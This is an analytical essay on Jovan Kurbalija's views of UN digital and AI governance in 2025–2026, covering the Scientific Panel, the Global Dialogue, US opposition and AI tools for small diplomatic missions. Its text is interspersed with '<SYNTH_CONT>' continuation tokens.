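Kurbalija said little about any of this. In his January 2026 session, three weeks after the General Assembly adopted the outcome, he remarked that he could spend hours on the IGF and the conclusion of WSIS, then turned to whether governments can protect their citizens' digital interests at all. He expected "many events, discussions" in 2026 but no real advance. He did not say whether governments had delivered the convergence he had asked for a year earlier.

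Efforts to coordinate had not got far by the middle of 2026. DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, wrote in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) that how the coordination would work in practice remained to be seen. A European internet governance meeting in May had proposed starting with "non-voting liaisons". Digital Watch's *Why Geneva’s AI week matters more than a single summit* describes how Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the WSIS Forum and the ITU's AI for Good summit in a single week in July. This saves distant delegations money on flights, but a mission of three would have needed all its staff to cover the three events. The WSIS Forum spent its first two days at ITU headquarters, away from the main conference centre, and CCRVoices thought the low-key setting made WSIS look like the "poor relation" of digital governance.

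## What does he expect of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue?

Kurbalija expects little from UN discussions of AI unless they eventually help people and small governments with real problems. He discussed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in January 2025, seven months before the General Assembly set their terms. In January 2026, before the Panel had met, he gave a gloomy forecast for digital governance in general. He has made no known comment on the Panel's members, its July 2026 report, the first Global Dialogue or Guterres's call in November for a framework on AI risks.

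### What the General Assembly created

Under resolution A/RES/79/325, the Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The members assess existing research and write one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can tell governments that AI-assisted fraud is growing, for example, but not which law to pass against it.

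At the Global Dialogue, governments and others discuss that report. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate, which is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". Each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. Neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel can order a government or a company to do anything.

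The Assembly also excluded military AI from the work of both bodies. They therefore cannot consider the army drone that Kurbalija discussed in January 2025, though they can consider a delivery drone with the same chip. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a separate expert group in Geneva, which was still trying to agree on the elements of an instrument in March, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026).

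Neither body has a dedicated budget. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources, much as it later did with the WSIS roadmap, so anything more ambitious depends on donors.

The Panel's first members come from all five UN regions and from universities, companies, civil society, government and the technical community, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Governments had created the Panel by consensus, but they had to vote on its members, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

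### Should governments control them?

In January 2025, a participant predicted a big fight over the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Kurbalija did not take a side, but he thought the fight could harm the cause of open participation. To explain why, he told the story of a diplomat from a small state who was lost among 4,000 people in Riyadh.

Kurbalija set conditions for letting outsiders take part. According to the transcript on Digital Watch, he said multistakeholder participation makes sense for AI because "you need expertise", but that it should come with full transparency, training for people from developing countries and honest communication with their governments. For example, if a company's engineer speaks at a UN meeting about how to test AI models, under these conditions the delegates should know who pays her, and a diplomat from a small state should have learned enough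 beforehand to question what she says.

He also wanted people to stop measuring inclusion by who sits on a panel. An IGF session may have a speaker from every community and still leave out their views, he said. He feared that inclusion would shrink in 2025. He thought the host city mattered too, since New York has a "more multilateral atmosphere" than Geneva. If he is right, the Dialogue will be less welcoming to outsiders when it moves to New York in 2027.

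Civil-society groups have a good answer to his complaint about the quarrel. They fear that governments with the final say will choose compliant scientists and keep human rights off the agenda. A government that uses facial recognition to track protesters has little reason to invite the protesters' lawyers to discuss it. The choice between the two models decides whether those lawyers can take part. Kurbalija advised civil society to bring expertise, hold governments to account and concentrate on concrete problems, which is sensible but assumes that these groups are already taking part.

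The August 2025 terms gave each side something. Governments appoint the scientists, but the scientists write their own report. The Dialogue has plenary sessions for governments and exchanges that others can join. Governments accepted these terms by consensus, which supports Kurbalija's view that many countries care more about having a forum they can use than about what it is called.

The Dialogue did not entirely solve the problem Kurbalija's diplomat faced, though. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that the Dialogue drew more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. The diplomat would have had a place in the governmental sessions, which is a real improvement on Riyadh, but the rest of the event would have felt much the same.

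Some of the help that Kurbalija wanted for developing countries came from outside the UN. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting that the organisation and a Delhi law centre held in Geneva straight after the Dialogue. Campaigners, academics and companies attended, many of them from the "Global Majority", meaning mostly Africa, Asia and Latin America. The same community had sent proposals to the Dialogue in advance. Sending proposals comes closer to including people's views than giving them a seat on a panel does, although it does not guarantee that anybody uses the proposals.

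### Whom can the channel owner call?

By January 2026 Kurbalija was less interested in who attends than in whether governance efforts were "helping citizen, company, community in our countries addressing their digital concerns", according to the Digital Watch transcript. His example was the Serbian whose YouTube channel was deleted and who had nowhere to complain. Kurbalija added that any government except the American and Chinese ones would have been just as helpless.

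Kurbalija asks whether AI will protect people's lives and dignity and help them realise their potential, and whether a meeting will help governments defend their citizens' interests abroad. After the big meetings, he said, "I don't get positive answers." He based this test on the social contract, under which citizens pay taxes and may have to do military service, and the state protects them in return. He thinks the state no longer manages this online. When the moderator asked about AI summits, he said he avoids the big ones because speakers keep repeating "ethics, bias, ethics, bias".

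His claim that governments are helpless is too pessimistic. The EU's Digital Services Act, which he mentioned in the same session, makes platforms such as YouTube explain why they have closed an account and consider the owner's complaint. If that fails, the owner can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform, or to court. A channel owner in Croatia, which is in the EU, has this right to complain, but one in neighbouring Serbia does not.

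The difference is that the EU has a law and a market that YouTube would not want to leave. A UN discussion cannot provide either. It could help Serbia learn from the EU's law, or help several small countries demand the same treatment together, which would be slow but still useful. Kurbalija did not say how a UN body should handle a case like this, apart from his old idea of an IGF help desk.

Diplo's February 2026 article *AI Summit in Geneva* also asks whom citizens, companies and countries can "call" about their AI problems, and who will "pick up the phone". Kurbalija had used the image in January 2025, when he compared his help desk to the old question of whom to call when you want to call Europe. The article expects AI governance to consist mostly of applying existing rules, and argues that governments often lack the will to apply them. It also suggests that the Scientific Panel learn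 from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has its secretariat in Geneva. The article is unsigned, so its views are Diplo's and not necessarily Kurbalija's.

### What happened in 2026

The year had the "many events, discussions" that Kurbalija forecast. An AI summit met in Delhi in February and the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. Ten days later Guterres spoke at a conference in Shanghai with more than 140 forums, and in November he attended the safety summit in Barbados. It is less clear whether any of this amounted to an advance.

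The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. According to the UN (2026), its main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), quotes a passage saying that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious ...".

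The members also found that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, and that the chance to write common rules may not last, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) reported that they expected great benefits for health, education and farming, but expected countries to share them fairly only if governments invest in infrastructure and people.

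The figure on computing power strongly supports Kurbalija's worry about exclusion risk. The warning of catastrophic harm fits less well with his advice to put existing risks first, because the Panel treated severe dangers as something governments should address now.

The human rights group Manushya Foundation (2026) said the Panel's report contained damning evidence about the accumulation of capital in AI but "refuses to land on a conclusion with teeth". This criticism is partly misdirected, because governments had told the Panel not to prescribe policy. A demand to break up companies, for example, would have gone beyond its mandate. In Tech Policy Press, McNeil (2026) argued that the UN's own vision for AI entrenches the concentration that its scientists had warned about.

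The Dialogue followed within a week. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who chaired it with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had presented it as a universal forum meant to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. But GDN Online noted that it was never supposed to produce a treaty. Guterres told the delegates that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The delegates could discuss the experiment but had no power to stop it, and the co-chairs would write up the discussion.

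The United States was the largest obstacle to anything stronger. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Five months later the United States voted against the Panel's members. In September 2026 President Trump brought together leading technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

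Against this background, Guterres called in Barbados for a risk framework by next year. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he argued that countries differ in their ability to deal with the dangers, and that those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can impose the testing regime he suggested as a start, so he evidently wants more than evidence and discussion, and his successor will have to persuade governments.

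American opposition would weaken such a framework but not make it useless. Other governments could require the same safety tests before they let a company sell its AI to hospitals or banks, wherever the company is based. Guterres made a similar point in July, when he said that if countries align on testing and responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". EU law protected the Croatian channel owner from an American company's decision in roughly the same way. But small countries would need to act together, because a company can ignore one small market more easily than thirty.

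### The case for a report and a forum

Kurbalija's test leaves out much of what the two bodies are for. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," Ressa told UN News (2026), and stressed that the Panel's science was available to every government. A rich country can ask its own AI institute whether a company's safety claims are true, but a health ministry in a poor country may have only the company's brochure. The Panel can tell the ministry's officials which kinds of claims the research supports and which they should distrust, though it cannot test the product for them.

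Before the Panel, Bengio already chaired a similar effort, the International AI Safety Report, which some 30 countries backed and which first appeared in full in January 2025. The Panel covers more ground. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) lists seven areas, including science, the economy, human rights, culture and child protection. The Panel also belongs to all member states, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss its evidence as the opinion of a Western group.

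Universal membership is also the main argument for the Dialogue. Governments and companies disagree about what the risks are, which safeguards they require and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Countries without large AI companies rarely get a say in these disputes. Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation are closing. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) pointed out that advanced chips and computing power remain concentrated in the United States and China. The Dialogue does not redistribute them, but it gives the countries without them a chance to find each other and agree on what to ask for.

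The IPCC, which Diplo recommended as a model, shows how evidence can lead to a treaty. Its first report appeared in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. Governments approve the main summary of an IPCC report line by line, which is slow but makes it difficult for them to disown the findings. The AI Panel's scientists do not need this approval. This lets them work much faster, but it also weakens the Panel, because no government has committed itself to anything they write.

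Speed matters more for AI than it did for climate science in 1990. The Panel said that governments need evidence before they make important decisions, but that the evidence may come too late. A yearly report shortens that delay but does not remove it.

Kurbalija's forecast that "we won't be advancing" was too sweeping, because 2026 brought real progress in setting up institutions. But he was right by his own standard, since neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue gave the Serbian channel owner anyone to call. The first Dialogue would have had to be a very different kind of meeting to change that.

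### AI for a mission of three

Kurbalija's most practical proposal is that the UN should use AI itself. In January 2025 he told small states to insist on being part of the process, and to build their own abilities rather than wait for others. He also wanted them to "push UN to make smart AI tools" that would help small missions, in addition to the automated meeting reports Diplo already produces.

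The UN has partly done this. It now publishes automatic transcripts of meetings, including the briefing that launched the Panel's report, in machine-readable formats. A three-person diplomatic mission could use a program to search a week of transcripts for its country's name, or for mentions of funding for computing power, and read only those passages.

The tool makes obvious mistakes. The automatic UN (2026) transcript of a General Assembly briefing on the Scientific Panel begins by repeating "I'm sorry" and "It's okay". The Assembly's president does not ask delegates to take their seats until the 23rd minute, so the software had probably transcribed background noise as speech. A missing "not" in a delegate's statement would be much harder to notice, and could lead a ministry to misread another country's position. The UN warns that these transcripts are not official records.

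In his 2025 blog post "Don't waste the crisis", Kurbalija argued that budget cuts were a chance to reorganise Geneva's UN agencies, diplomatic missions and NGOs (together known as International Geneva) around AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI could be Geneva’s lifeline in times of crisis*. He proposed apprenticeships in which staff would learn by building AI tools themselves, and a Geneva AI Fund to pay for training and local projects. Organisations would test new systems in limited trials, or "sandboxes", before using them more widely. He also hoped that AI would reduce paperwork for NGOs and flatten old hierarchies.

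A follow-up post discussed the city's more than one thousand translators and interpreters, whose work AI had begun to automate. Digital Watch's *Linguists find new purpose in the age of AI* describes Kurbalija's argument that they could find a new role because AI still struggles with meaning. In January 2026 he added that international organisations could help people verify information. He said that visitors used to come to Diplo's website to find things out and now come to check what a chatbot has told them.

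Apprenticeships and small trials cost little, so they are worth trying even if they might fail. The fund seems less likely while donors are cutting their contributions. Flatter hierarchies would also require more than the technology, since a manager who wants to approve every document can insist on approving the AI's drafts too.

A small mission also can't rely on whatever summary the software produces. Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI* warns that generic summaries miss the nuances of diplomatic language, and that AI tools have trouble with accents, acronyms and institutional jargon. A fishing nation may care about one sentence on ocean data that a general summary leaves out. To get that sentence included, the mission has to tell the system what matters to its country. If the system belongs to a foreign company, the mission may be handing over knowledge that Kurbalija wants states to protect.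 He proposes running a local system instead, but someone has to maintain it and check its work.

Even a perfect report would cover only part of diplomacy. Delegates often settle the wording of a text in corridors and small groups, where nobody records them. When the chair asks whether anyone objects to a draft, a mission that follows the meeting only by transcript has nobody in the room to answer.
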